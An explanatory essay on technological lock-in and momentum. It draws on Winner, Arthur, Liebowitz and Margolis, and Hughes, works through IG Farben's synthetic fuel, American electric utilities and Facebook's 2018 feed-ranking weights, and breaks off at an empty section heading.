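# How embedded, indispensable technologies come to escape their operators' intentions

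## What it means for a technology to escape its operators' intentions

An operator is the person or organisation that runs a technology and can change its settings or switch it off. A technology escapes its operators' intentions when it keeps doing something they did not intend, and they know this but leave it running because changing or stopping it would be too expensive or disruptive. Critics have said this of railways, power grids, weapons programmes, school examinations and, more recently, social media. Political theorists usually discuss it under the heading of autonomous technology. Economists began studying part of the problem in the 1980s as lock-in, in which a technology stays in use because leaving it is expensive or disruptive, even if an alternative would be better.

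A technology can escape its operators' intentions without having a will of its own. This kind of escape is also much less severe than the scenarios in which people permanently lose control of AI, because somebody could still end it by accepting the losses that would follow. What needs explaining is why nobody does.

### The tool picture and why large systems break it

Most people have a simple picture of how tools work. Someone wants a shelf on the wall, decides on screws rather than glue, drives them in, and checks whether the shelf is level. The same person sets the goal, chooses the means, uses them, and judges the result, in that order. If the result is bad, that person can choose differently next time.

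The political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, thought this sequence was the exception in modern life. One reason is that hardly anyone in a large system handles all of it. An electricity company's customer flips a switch at the last step. Winner preferred to call this "utilization", because the customer had no say in what the network was for or how engineers built it. The engineers and clerks in the middle keep their own parts running, and their employers judge them on how smoothly those parts run. Whoever first decided what the network was for may have retired decades ago.

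The rest of his case is about how size changes management. A large technical enterprise ties up capital and labour for years, and it works only if suppliers, customers, lawmakers and neighbouring systems all behave as expected. Any of these that managers do not control can wreck the schedule. So they plan, and at this scale planning includes bringing outside things under control, for example by buying the supplier or signing the customer to a long contract. This is ordinary, competent management. But the purpose of the enterprise is also set from outside. If voters or buyers can change their minds about what it is for, they are as much of a hazard as a strike at the steelworks, and managers have the same motive to do something about it. The people inside can therefore end up shaping the wants they had set out to serve, without anyone acting wickedly.

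Winner called the result reverse adaptation, which he defined as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". His most everyday example is the American college entrance test. A machine-scored, multiple-choice paper can measure only what a pupil can show with pencil marks in four hours. Pupils and teachers soon learned what counted. An official of the testing organisation passed on teachers' warning that schools would stop valuing writing if the College Board did not test it. The score was a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system uses in place of the goal people care about, and people in the schools were adjusting the goal to fit it. Winner saw the same thing happen when broad wishes narrow into wishes for particular equipment. Wanting to get about becomes wanting a car, and anyone who wants a car also wants, knowingly or not, the upkeep of everything a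 car needs.

### Winner's five patterns

He described five patterns at the scale of whole industries. He writes as if "the system" did these things, though the actors are managers and officials. The wording makes for uneasy reading, but he says plainly that he means large aggregates with human beings "fully present, acting, and thinking".

Large technical systems get control of their markets. Winner took from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith three ways a firm can escape the discipline of buyers: it can buy its supplier or its outlet, grow big enough to dictate prices to smaller firms, or settle amounts and prices years ahead by contract, ideally with the state. These systems also influence the commissions and laws meant to regulate them. Winner's examples of this include the railroads, the oil companies and the public utilities, though he thought the best examples were public agencies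 such as the US Army Corps of Engineers.

The idea of technology as a tool is even harder to apply to a system that has finished its job, because people put a tool away when they are done with it. After NASA landed men on the moon, its officials looked for a new mission, such as a shuttle, a trip to Mars or colonies in space. Winner heard the same argument behind each proposal, that nobody should break up the team. He spelled out this logic using the example of aircraft makers. The nation may not need a new bomber, but the firms need the contract, and Los Angeles, Seattle and Houston need the firms, so "the nation needs the aircraft."

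A system's managers can also shape the needs it serves, using advertising and product design until customers want what the plant can already make. Winner accepted that people really have these wants, but said the wants were not autonomous. He conceded that human wants have always depended on what a society can supply, and answered that deliberate stimulation of wants had gone further than in any earlier period. That may well be true, but he offers no measurement of it.

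The last pattern is the discovery of a crisis, typically a threat or a shortage, that justifies growth. Defence officials find that a "gap" has opened with a foreign power just as Congress loses interest in new hardware. An energy company announces that supplies are running low. These claims may be true, but the people who stand to gain from expansion hold nearly all the information. Outsiders can agree that there is a shortage, but they are in no position to ask what kind it is or what else might relieve it. In the 1970s, American power companies advertised luxury electrical appliances while warning of an energy crisis, which Winner called a double reverse adaptation.

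Winner's claims are easy to overstate. By a crisis of steering, he meant that the relation between driver and car is not what people assume, not "that there is no one at the wheel". He treats stories of living machines, from *Frankenstein* onward, as symbols of human effort that comes back to its makers in an unfamiliar form. His later essay *Do Artifacts have Politics?* rejects "naive technological determinism", the idea that technology develops by some internal dynamic and then moulds society to fit. He also did not think the five patterns were universal, or wrong in themselves.

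He did not show how common they are, either. He suggested working out how much of the US federal budget or of consumer spending follows the tool picture and how much follows reverse adaptation, but said that doing so was not his purpose. His cases are mostly American and mostly from the decades just before he wrote, and he picked them because they fit, so they illustrate his hypothesis well but do not establish it.

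### From scale to habit

Winner's account of what people inside a large system do is stronger than his account of why everyone else tolerates it. Four mechanisms, working roughly in sequence, explain that tolerance.

A technology starts to drift from its operators' intentions because of scale. The owner of a shop with fifty customers can check whether the shop is serving each of them as it should, but an operator with fifty million users has to rely on rules and proxies. A small gap between the proxy and the goal is then repeated in every transaction. Scale alone does not trap the operator, who can still shut down even an enormous system if nobody needs it.

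Operators are trapped by economic dependence, which means that people or firms would lose income or essential services if the technology stopped. Every correction then harms someone, and even an improvement can hurt dependants as badly as a shutdown, because they have planned around the system as it is, including its faults. Winner thought essential services such as electricity, water and transport could make "tremendous demands on society as a whole" because a society that refuses those demands gets bad service at best.

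Even when people depend on a technology, a legislature could order a change and compensate those who lose by it. Political defence blocks this. The term means action by operators, users or dependants to stop law or policy from constraining the technology. The defenders need not admire it. An aircraft worker in Seattle may defend a new bomber while privately thinking it is pointless.

Political defence takes effort and would wear out if people stayed angry, but mostly they do not. Through social normalisation, using a technology becomes expected, so people who abstain are at a social disadvantage, and people stop noticing its faults. Winner quotes E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a woman living underground does not hear the hum of the machine that keeps her alive, "for she had been born with it in her ears". Winner calls the attraction of technology a "license to forget",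 because people want it to be there and to work without having to think about how. Normalisation also increases scale, since those who cannot comfortably abstain become users. The historian Thomas Hughes called the combined effect technological momentum, meaning a large system's growing resistance to changes of direction as capital, skills and interests gather around it.

The order can vary. A weapons project may have supporters in the legislature before it has employed anybody. But the chain is a causal claim, so evidence can count against it. If it is right, a very large system should be fairly easy to withdraw when it has few dependants or when its dependants have no political voice. If operators find such systems just as hard to change as the others, something else is causing the difficulty.

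### What counts as escape and what does not

Given these mechanisms, escape can be defined more strictly as a lasting gap between what a system does and what its operator intended. The operator or an overseer sees the gap but does not close it because doing so would mean giving up too much. An overseer is a court, regulator, legislature or government with authority over the operator.

This definition separates escape from the operator and escape from the overseer, which Winner's patterns combine. A company that buys up its suppliers, or tames the commission that regulates it, may be getting exactly what its directors want, in which case only the overseer has lost control. Escape from the overseer has the same form as escape from the operator, except that the purpose is the one in a statute or court order, and the authority sees the departure and finds it too expensive to act. Winner mentions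 Standard Oil spending millions to fight antipollution laws; the firm knew what it was doing and meant to go on doing it. The college test looks more like escape from the operator, at least if the College Board kept to multiple choice because marking essays for a whole country cost too much. The difference matters for remedies, because a tougher regulator might well have dealt with Standard Oil but would not have helped an examiner who already wanted to test writing and could not afford to.

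Escape also excludes plain malfunction and harm that the operator intended or meant to profit from. A wrong entry on a computerised bank statement is unintended, but the bank corrects it within a few days or weeks and nobody lobbies to keep it. The Lockheed Aircraft Corporation had not lost control of a machine when it paid millions of dollars in bribes to officials in Japan and the Netherlands to sell its aeroplanes, as was revealed in the 1970s.

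Karl Marx suspected that most talk of runaway machinery was really about ownership. He argued that workers experience the factory as an alien power because it belongs to somebody else, who profits greatly from it. The suspicion is worth keeping, but Winner, drawing on the social theorists Jacques Ellul and Herbert Marcuse, replies that profiting from a machine does not prove that one controls it; an elite may only have "a comfortable seat for the ride". Whether Marx or Winner is right about a given company is a question of fact, and memos and minutes are usually better evidence than theory.

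The definition requires somebody to see the gap between what the operators intend and what the technology does. Winner describes how American intelligence staff during the Vietnam War counted the bridges and roads that bombing had destroyed, until a study commissioned from outside analysts found that, as of July 1966, the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the fighting in the South. Planners who had only the counts were mistaken, which is not enough for escape, but a campaign that continues after such a report reaches the people in charge may count as escape.

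Operators tend to call a change impossible rather than say how much disruption it would cause. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the German army's deployment to the west. Moltke answered that the arrangements had taken a year of intricate work and could not be altered once settled. Barbara Tuchman, the historian whose account Winner follows, points to evidence that the army could have altered them. Moltke probably believed what he said. People who run large systems often cannot tell an impossible change from a ruinously disruptive one, so when they call a change impossible, an outsider should treat this as evidence, though not very reliable evidence, that it would be ruinously disruptive.

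Reverse adaptation, in which operators revise their aims to fit what the system already does, can hide an escape entirely. The operators will sincerely report that everything is going to plan, though only their aims have changed. The system's behavior therefore has to be compared with what they wrote or said they intended when they built it, or when they made the change at issue.

### A worked example of lock-in

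Suppose a hundred people all use technology A. It is worth 10 to each of them, plus 0.1 for every person who uses it, so each gets 20. Technology B is worth 15, plus 0.1 per user. Someone who switches to B alone gets 15.1, a loss of 4.9. If all hundred switched, each would get 25, a gain of 5. Each person can know that everyone would be better off with B and still sensibly stay with A.

The choice changes as people move:

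| People already on B | Worth to the next person of staying with A | Worth to the next person of moving to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15.1 |
| 24 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| 25 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| 99 | 10.1 | 25 |

Once 25 people have moved to B, everyone else gains by following. But the first 25 get only 17.5 each at that point, less than the 20 they gave up. A group would need at least 51 members to be better off moving together if no one else followed. Each departure also makes the technology left behind worth less to those who still use it, even though the technology itself has not changed.

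In a locked-in market, heavy use is poor evidence that people are content. Suppose that A, in the example, develops a fault that reduces its value to every user by 4. Each user now gets 16, which is still more than 15.1, so no one leaves, and an operator who watches the number of users will see nothing wrong.

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the general theory with a model that he set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and developed in a well-known 1989 article. In the model, people choose between technologies A and B one at a time, in an unpredictable order. Half lean towards A and half towards B. Each person picks whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which is what economists mean here by increasing returns. In the numbers that Douglas Puffert's *Path Dependence*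 adapts from the 1989 article, a person who leans towards B initially values B at 10 and A at 8, a person who leans towards A does the reverse, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. A lead of 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 adoptions therefore cancels a person's initial preference. Until one technology gets that far ahead, the lead rises and falls at random. Past that point, even people who lean towards the trailing technology choose the leader, so the lead can only grow.

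Arthur showed that in this model one technology ends up with all the new adopters, with probability one, and that even an observer who knew everyone's tastes and costs could not predict which. The winner need not be the better technology. In another of his tables, A starts at 10 and gains 0.1 per adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Each newcomer compares only their current worth and chooses A, so nobody discovers how good B would have become. Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions, whereas economists had tended to take it for granted that they do.

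Arthur's adopters never switch, whereas the hundred people above could leave any day, but his finding about policy still applies. He argued that small subsidies to the excluded technology achieve nothing, while large ones shift the whole market and drive the incumbent out. If each of the hundred people is offered a payment of 4 to move, a lone mover gets 19.1, so nobody moves, but a payment of 5 makes everybody move. An overseer who corrects things gradually, with modest fines and incentives, may therefore see no response for years and wrongly conclude that users do not care.

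### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that this literature claims far too much. They grant that history affects the economy, but say the effect is often harmless. Sometimes it is regrettable, but nobody could have known better at the time, or fixing it would cost more than it is worth. Neither case, they say, is inefficient in any meaningful sense. The case that would challenge economic theory is remediable error, in which people knew or could have found out that a better arrangement was feasible and it still did not come about. They argue that this requires very restrictive conditions, because somebody must know enough to see the better option and still pass up the profit in it.

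Their point applies to the worked example. Moving all hundred people to B creates a gain of 500. To start the movement, somebody could compensate each of the first 25 for what that person loses by moving at that moment: 4.9 for the first, 4.7 for the second, and so on down to 0.1, for a total of 62.5. B's owner should be glad to pay that and recover it later through the price. If nobody moves to B anyway, the gain of 5 per person may not have been real, because the calculation left out retraining, new equipment and the work of getting a hundred people to agree. Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the famous cases. They found that the evidence that the QWERTY keyboard is far worse than its rival rested on dubious experiments. They also argued that VHS beat Betamax because its larger cassette held a longer recording, which is what buyers wanted.

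The defenders have several answers, some stronger than others. Paul David, the economist who made QWERTY famous, argues in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that the classification itself is of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy. Puffert replies more concretely that people who choose a new technology usually cannot foresee how its worth will develop, so the profitable rescue never begins.

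Puffert also describes a case that comes close to the remediable error Liebowitz and Margolis doubted. British railways hauled coal in very small wagons until after the Second World War. According to research that Puffert cites, replacing the wagons and the equipment around them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the wagons belonged to collieries and other private owners, regulation obliged the railways either to carry them or to pay compensation, and the savings would have appeared only once a large share of the old wagons had been replaced. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry. However, one historian has defended them as convenient for small deliveries, and Puffert admits that nobody has estimated the cost of changing the rules sooner.

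Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) later limited their claim, writing that assertions of lock-in to inferior technologies lack empirical support "in private markets" and that less is known elsewhere. Their claim therefore does not cover systems run by governments or kept in use by law.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence, from a private market. It reports experiments, with real money at stake, on what TikTok and Instagram were worth to college students. On the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, the platforms made the students better off. Once the researchers counted the harm that a platform does to people who are not on it, the total turned negative. Many active users would have preferred the platform not to exist. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, published under the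 same title, gives a monetary measure of social normalisation: participants without accounts would have paid $67 to have others deactivate TikTok and $39 to have them deactivate Instagram. The sample consists of students, who probably feel the pressure more than most people do. Still, the finding shows a weakness in the argument from profit. An entrepreneur who owns B can subsidise the first people to switch to it and recover the money later, but nobody can do the same for the absence of TikTok, because nobody owns it.

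Liebowitz and Margolis's argument bears less on escape than one might expect, because they were asking whether markets waste wealth, while escape concerns whether a system still does what its operator meant it to do. A gap that persists because closing it costs more than it is worth is not a failure by their standard, but it is an escape by definition. Their argument does establish that an escape is not automatically a mistake, and that leaving the system alone may be the right decision for everyone concerned. But the coal wagons show that whether a change is too expensive depends on whose costs are counted. The cost that kept the wagons on the rails was the railways' private cost, which the law had pushed well above the cost to the country.

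### Six questions for any case

Anyone who says that a particular technology has escaped its operators owes answers to six questions.

1. What did the operator intend? Statements from the time count for more than later ones, for the reason that reverse adaptation gives.
2. What did the system come to do? A complaint is not enough; somebody has to have measured the gap, or at least documented it.
3. Who depended on it, and what would they have lost if it had stopped or changed?
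4. Who defended it, by what means, and against which overseer?
5. What came to seem normal, so that people stopped objecting or found it awkward to abstain?
6. Did anyone correct it, and at what cost to whom? If the correction turned out to be cheap, cost was not what had held it up, and the case was probably neglect, or somebody's intention, all along.

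## Synthetic fuel and electric power: where the idea of technological momentum came from

Thomas Hughes set out the idea of technological momentum in a 1969 article on hydrogenation in Germany. Hydrogenation means chemically combining hydrogen with another substance, which German chemists had learned to do on an industrial scale at very high pressure. Hughes wanted to explain how IG Farben, the German chemical combine, came to make petrol from coal under contract to the Nazi government. His answer was largely that by 1933 the company had put twenty years of money, skill and careers into high-pressure chemistry and needed a use for them.

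### From ammonia to petrol

The high-pressure work began with ammonia, the raw material for nitrogen fertiliser and explosives. BASF, which later merged into IG Farben, wanted to make it from nitrogen and hydrogen at about 200 atmospheres. Hydrogen at that pressure attacks the carbon in steel and makes it brittle (Stranges, 1984, *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*). Carl Bosch, who led the project, solved this with an inner tube of soft iron or low-carbon steel and an outer tube with small holes that let leaking hydrogen escape harmlessly. His colleague Alwin Mittasch ran about 6,500 experiments on 2,500 substances to find a cheap catalyst. BASF opened its first ammonia plant in 1913 and a second, at Leuna, in 1917. By the end of the First World War, the two plants could make 620 tonnes a day.

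BASF's managers had wanted ammonia, and they got it, along with abilities that were not specific to ammonia. *Fueling the Third Reich* (Krammer, 1978) lists these as making hydrogen cheaply from coal, running factories at high pressure, and working with catalysts. These abilities gave the firm good reason to look for other substances to combine with hydrogen.

The managers wanted a new product, and methanol was an easy choice because the firm already knew most of what was needed to make it. The process reacts hydrogen with carbon monoxide over a catalyst at 200 to 300 atmospheres. In 1923 Matthias Pier, who had learned the ammonia work under Mittasch, brought it to industrial scale.

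Petrol was a much bigger step. Bosch became interested in it in 1923, according to *Die Geschichte der Benzinsynthese in den Leunawerken und ihre ökologischen Folgeerscheinungen* (Baumann, 1996), a history based on the Leuna archives. Germany had plenty of coal but almost no oil, and geologists were predicting that the world's oil would soon run out. Brown coal contains about 6 per cent hydrogen and petrol about 15 per cent, so making petrol from coal meant adding hydrogen, which looked like a task BASF had already mastered. The chemist Friedrich Bergius had shown before the war that hydrogen under pressure could turn coal into oil. BASF's chemists improved his process by using better catalysts and splitting it into stages. In June 1926 Bosch decided to build a large plant at Leuna.

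The engineers had not yet made the process work at that size. From 1927 to 1929 they struggled with leaks, temperature control, and hydrogen and sulphur eating into the equipment. In June 1929 Bosch, short of money, confined the coal work to small trials. Leuna, a plant meant to free Germany from oil, hydrogenated tar and petroleum instead of coal.

Then the price of petrol fell from 18 pfennigs a litre to 4. In 1932 experts reported that, for the national economy, there was "no incentive" to keep making petrol by hydrogenation. The board refused to close the plant and decided to convert it to brown coal. Baumann suspects that Bosch swung the decision, because he cared more about high-pressure technology than about costs. Bosch had just shared a Nobel Prize for that technology, and in his Nobel lecture he emphasised that new processes take time to become profitable. In *Managing Change*,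 Hughes describes two consulting engineers of the early twentieth century, when regional power networks were spreading, who treated finance and political power as means of getting a technology into use. Bosch seems to have shared their attitude.

Past spending can make the next project cheaper, even though economists tell managers to ignore it because no decision can bring the money back. BASF already had the chemists, the hydrogen and the experience, so methanol cost it less to develop than it would have cost a newcomer. Trying petrol in 1926 was also a reasonable bet if oil was about to run short. The 1932 decision is harder to defend this way, because the reports dealt with prospects, not past spending, and the prospects were bad. By continuing, the board could still save an organisation that would have lost its purpose if the plant closed, and keep the chance that somebody else would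 cover the losses.

### The contract of December 1933

Only the state could cover the losses. Heinrich Brüning's government, which fell in 1932, had already raised the duty on imported petrol. According to Krammer, IG Farben then negotiated with the short-lived Schleicher government for guarantees against losses on any expansion. Meanwhile, the Nazi press was attacking the synthetic fuel programme. According to the Mazal Library's copy of the Nuremberg trial record, two of the firm's men, Heinrich Buetefisch and Heinrich Gattineau, went to see Hitler in 1932, and he assured them that the attacks would stop and that he would support the programme. The firm sought guarantees before it knew who would be in power, which is good evidence that the pressure came from the plant and the people committed to it, not just from Nazi policy.

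IG Farben and the Economics Ministry signed the contract on 14 December 1933. The government guaranteed a price and a market for ten years, and in return the firm agreed to expand production to 350,000 tonnes a year by the end of 1935 and hand over profits above an agreed level. A witness in the trial record at the Mazal Library recalled telling Gottfried Feder, a state secretary in the new government, that Leuna had to stop at 100,000 tonnes for financial reasons. The contract removed that limit, but it also took away the managers' freedom to decide how much to make. According to Buetefisch's account in the library's transcript, the firm owed the state about 91 million reichsmarks in surplus profits.

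Up to the signing, this fits the definition of escape fairly well. The managers had intended to sell petrol at a profit. They could see that they were not, but they kept going because stopping meant giving up the plant and the work of their best people. After 1933 the plant served the aims of the government paying for it, and what had been a drain on one company soon seemed a normal part of national policy. By 1936 Hermann Göring was in charge of a plan to make Germany completely independent of foreign fuel within eighteen months. Nobody changed the policy before the war, which destroyed the German fuel industry.

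A serious rival explanation is that the Nazis wanted domestic fuel for rearmament and would have had it regardless of IG Farben's history. In September 1934 the Economics Ministry forced the main brown-coal companies into a combine called BRABAG and made them pay for new synthetic fuel plants. Those companies had no twenty-year investment in high-pressure chemistry to protect, so the state could evidently create an industry without momentum. Momentum better explains why the Nazis found a partly proven process and a willing partner in 1933. It does not make the outcome inevitable, because IG Farben's board knew what petrol cost in 1932 and still voted against closing the plant.

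### Load factor and the growth of power networks

Hughes's best-known book, *Networks of Power* (1983), covers electric supply in Chicago, Berlin and London from 1880 to 1930. The power companies, whose product did not lose money, grew because of arithmetic that every manager in the industry understood.

Power companies had no economical way to store electricity, so they had to own enough generators for the busiest moment of the year and pay interest on them even when the generators were idle. The load factor measures how well a company uses its plant. It is the average demand over a period divided by the highest demand in that period.

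A town that uses electricity mainly for lighting might need 1,000 kilowatts for four hours in the evening and 100 kilowatts for the other twenty. It would use 6,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 250 kilowatts, so the load factor would be 25 per cent. If interest and other fixed charges on the plant were $240 a day, they would add up to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour before the company bought any coal.

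Now suppose a chemical works agrees to take 600 kilowatts during the twenty quiet hours and nothing in the evening. The company then sells three times as much electricity from the same generators. If coal and other running costs come to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, anything the chemical works pays above that helps to pay for the power plant. A low rate for such a customer can therefore lower everyone else's bills.

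A company can get a similar benefit by connecting places with different patterns of electricity use. Suppose a nearby factory district needs 1,000 kilowatts for ten hours during the day and 100 for the other fourteen. Two separate companies would need generators totaling 2,000 kilowatts. A joint network would need only 1,100, because the two peaks come at different times.

| Who the plant serves | Generators needed (kW) | Sold per day (kWh) | Load factor | Fixed cost per kWh |
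|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting town | 1,000 | 6,000 | 25% | 4.0 cents |
| Lighting town and chemical works | 1,000 | 18,000 | 75% | 1.3 cents |
| Factory district | 1,000 | 11,400 | 48% | 2.1 cents |
| Lighting town and factory district, joined | 1,100 | 17,400 | 66% | 1.5 cents |

Joining the town to the factory district saves $216 a day in fixed charges. If the line between them costs less than that a day, the bigger network is cheaper, and the same calculation applies to the next town.

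Samuel Insull, once Thomas Edison's secretary, built a career on this. He took over the small Chicago Edison Company in 1892, when the city had about twenty competing suppliers, and by 1907 he had combined them into a near-monopoly. In *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of his 1989 book *American Genesis*, Hughes describes how Insull studied the daily curve of demand and worked to raise demand when it was low. He offered cheap rates to customers who would use power at quiet times. In 1909 he opened an "Electric Shop" to sell household appliances and display electric machinery. New steam turbines were much bigger than the engines they replaced, so each station needed a larger territory. Insull used his political influence to enlarge his franchise in Chicago, then to press for state regulation in place of city regulation.

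Hughes thought the search for a varied load was an important and neglected cause of this kind of growth, which people often put down to greed. He did not deny that power-company bosses liked money and power, but he is right that the arithmetic would push even a public-spirited manager towards expansion. However, it only shows that networks should be connected, not that one company should own them, since separate companies can sell each other electricity over a shared line.

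Filling the valleys in demand also had no natural end. After the Second World War, utilities promoted air conditioners, which created a new peak on hot summer afternoons. A company that builds generators for a new peak has new idle hours to fill, and therefore a motive to promote another use. Winner would have recognised the pattern of managers encouraging wants that suit their equipment. Customers were mostly pleased, and they did get cheap power and useful machines.

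Insull got roughly what he intended, at least until his holding companies collapsed in the Depression, so the growth of Chicago's network did not escape his intentions. Momentum only resists a change of direction, and a system can have plenty of it while developing as its managers want. It causes escape only when someone who runs or oversees the system wants to change its direction and finds that too expensive.

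### Between determinism and social construction

Like Winner, Hughes rejected technological determinism, the belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change, and London was one of his main reasons. Hughes (1991) reports in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that while Chicago had a single network fed by a few large stations, greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, supplying power at 10 different frequencies. A Londoner might use one kind of electricity to make toast, another to light an office and a third to read at home. London's engineers were as good as Chicago's and could buy the same equipment. The systems differed because laws passed from 1882 onwards kept London's electric supply within the boundaries of local governments. The British valued those governments and did not want networks to grow beyond their control. As a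 result, their electricity was expensive.

Sociologists took the argument further in the 1980s with the social construction of technology, the view that technical designs are shaped by the groups that fought over them. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's standard example is the bicycle. In the late nineteenth century, racers, tourists, women and elderly men all wanted different things from it, so makers built different machines. No engineer could have predicted which would survive, because that depended on how much influence each group had.

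Hughes accepted much of this for young technologies. He argued that society has most influence over a system early on, while legislators, customers and engineers can still choose between designs without losing much. As the system grows, society loses influence over it and is increasingly shaped by it. Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, draw on his work to explain why. Successful managers bring outside influences under their control, so fewer outsiders can disturb the system. The factories that tool up to supply it, the universities that train engineers for it and the banks that lend against it are as much a part of its momentum as the machines.

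Hughes was equally firm that momentum is not autonomy, writing that large systems are not "driverless vehicles carrying society to destinations unknown and perhaps undesired". He thought people could redirect even a system with great momentum, though usually only when accident, catastrophe and a change of mind came together. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he described Britain's refusal of big power networks as a culture successfully defending itself. The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, similarly interprets momentum as a set of limits and opportunities within which people still choose. The essay *Momentum* takes a darker view, calling large systems "monstrous" and hard for even political authorities to steer.

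The word "momentum" can mislead, because a moving body keeps going when nobody pushes it, but a power network would fail quickly if its staff went home. Its apparent inertia comes from many people working to keep things as they are. The term also becomes circular if the only evidence that a system has momentum is that nobody has managed to change it. An analyst can avoid this by counting the capital, specialists and allied organisations before looking at whether attempts at change failed.

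### What happens to mature systems

By that count, American electric utilities had enormous momentum in the 1960s. In 2004 money, households paid about 544 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1892 and about 10 cents in 1970. Consumption grew by an average of 7 per cent a year from 1920 to 1973. Steady growth and falling prices seemed normal, and hardly anyone had a reason to object. Insull had argued for state regulation as early as 1898, because it would protect power companies from competitors and takeover by city governments, and reassure their lenders. The resulting regulators had few resources and enjoyed being associated with a popular industry, and Hirsh and Sovacool conclude that the utilities had captured them.

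Then the technology stopped improving. The most efficient power stations proved unreliable, as did generators above about 1,000 megawatts. The 1973 oil crisis made fuel more expensive, and utilities that had been cutting prices for decades had to ask to raise them. In 1978 Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, an obscure part of which encouraged small plants that generated electricity and then used the leftover steam in industry. These plants competed well, which undermined the claim that electric supply was a natural monopoly, a business that one firm can run more cheaply than several. Many states then opened their markets. Companies other than utilities owned 1.5 per cent of the nation's generating capacity in 1992 and 34.7 per cent in 2003.

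The change did not go smoothly in California. The utilities won the right to charge customers for expensive power stations that competition would make nearly worthless, and the state then suspended competition after the electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. Still, banks, equipment makers and universities that had supported the utilities for most of a century moved on to serving the newcomers once the old arrangement was no longer profitable.

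*Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) attempts to describe what generally happens after a system gains momentum. In reconfiguration, its managers adapt and mostly stay in control, for instance by connecting it to neighbouring systems or dropping unprofitable customers. In contestation, outsiders challenge that control. South Africa's state power company, Eskom, has faced independent wind and solar producers since about 2008 and has resisted them by delaying contracts to buy their power. In decline, the system loses service, territory or users. The three can overlap, and a system can go back and forth between them. The paper concludes that fully established systems rarely decline completely.

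This scheme is useful as a description but is a weak test of Hughes's account, because it allows a system to adapt, be fought over, recover or shrink in almost any order, which rules out very little. Sovacool and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the phases and did not count how many large systems had survived and how many had not.

Their account of American streetcars is more of a challenge to Hughes. By the First World War nearly every town of more than 10,000 people had a streetcar system. By 1937 only 4 per cent of cities with public transport relied on streetcars alone, and half had only buses. So a large investment in track, wiring and vehicles does not protect a system whose users can leave one at a time. In the worked example of lock-in, anyone who switched first lost out, but a streetcar passenger could take a bus or buy a car without waiting for others to do the same.

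Exactly what people depend on also matters. American households needed electricity in 1978 as much as they had in 1968, but they did not need it to come from a utility's own generators. Congress could therefore let in competitors without anyone having to give up their lights or refrigerators. The utilities' owners stood to lose, and they had political influence, but they could no longer present the loss of their monopoly as a danger to the power supply.

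## Facebook's feed: a ranking change that worked against its stated purpose

Facebook could change what nearly three billion people saw in its News Feed, the scroll of posts that users see when they open the site, by editing a short table of numbers, whereas an electric utility that wants to change direction has to build different power stations. If money already spent on equipment were all that kept a large system on its course, the News Feed should have been one of the easiest to correct.

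In January 2018 Facebook, the company now called Meta, changed how its feed ranked posts, saying it wanted to bring friends and families closer together. By that autumn its own staff were warning that the new ranking gave more reach to angry and divisive posts. Managers argued for two more years about what to do. This became public in 2021, when newspapers reported on a large collection of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had disclosed to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

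### How the feed orders posts

Facebook once showed posts in chronological order, which works poorly when there are too many to read. Instagram, which belongs to the same company, reported that by 2016, before it began ranking posts, its users were missing 70 per cent of what was in their feeds. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, cites this figure in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where he also reconstructs Facebook's 2018 ranking formula from the company's public descriptions and Haugen's documents.

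The software first cuts the available posts down to a few hundred. For each one, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to like it, reshare it, comment on it and so on, based mostly on how similar people have responded to similar posts. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that employees have chosen and adds up the results. It then adjusts the total for how close the user is to whoever posted, and sorts the posts from highest score to lowest. Finally, it reorders some posts so that a friend who posts often doesn't fill the screen.

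*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, by Metz for CNN Business, describes an internal note that gave the weights for the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment (about five words or more) was worth 30.

Suppose a user's cousin posted a holiday photograph and a friend reshared an article attacking a politician. The probabilities below are invented.

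| Action | Weight | Chance for the photograph | Points | Chance for the article | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Plain reshare | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Long comment | 30 | 2% | 0.60 | 5% | 1.50 |
| Total | | | 1.05 | | 1.75 |

The user is eight times as likely to like the photograph as the article, but the article still ranks higher. The order depends almost entirely on the weight given to comments. If a long comment were worth less than about 6.7 points, the photograph would rank higher. A congratulatory comment adds as many points as an insult of the same length.

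Facebook discounted interactions between people who were not close. The multiplier for strangers was 0.3, so if the article had come directly from someone the user did not know, its score would have dropped to about 0.53, well below the photograph's. But once a friend reshares the article, the user is arguing with a friend, and the discount for strangers no longer applies. A formula meant to favour friends could therefore spread a stranger's provocative post widely, as long as friends kept resharing it.

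### Two aims for one formula

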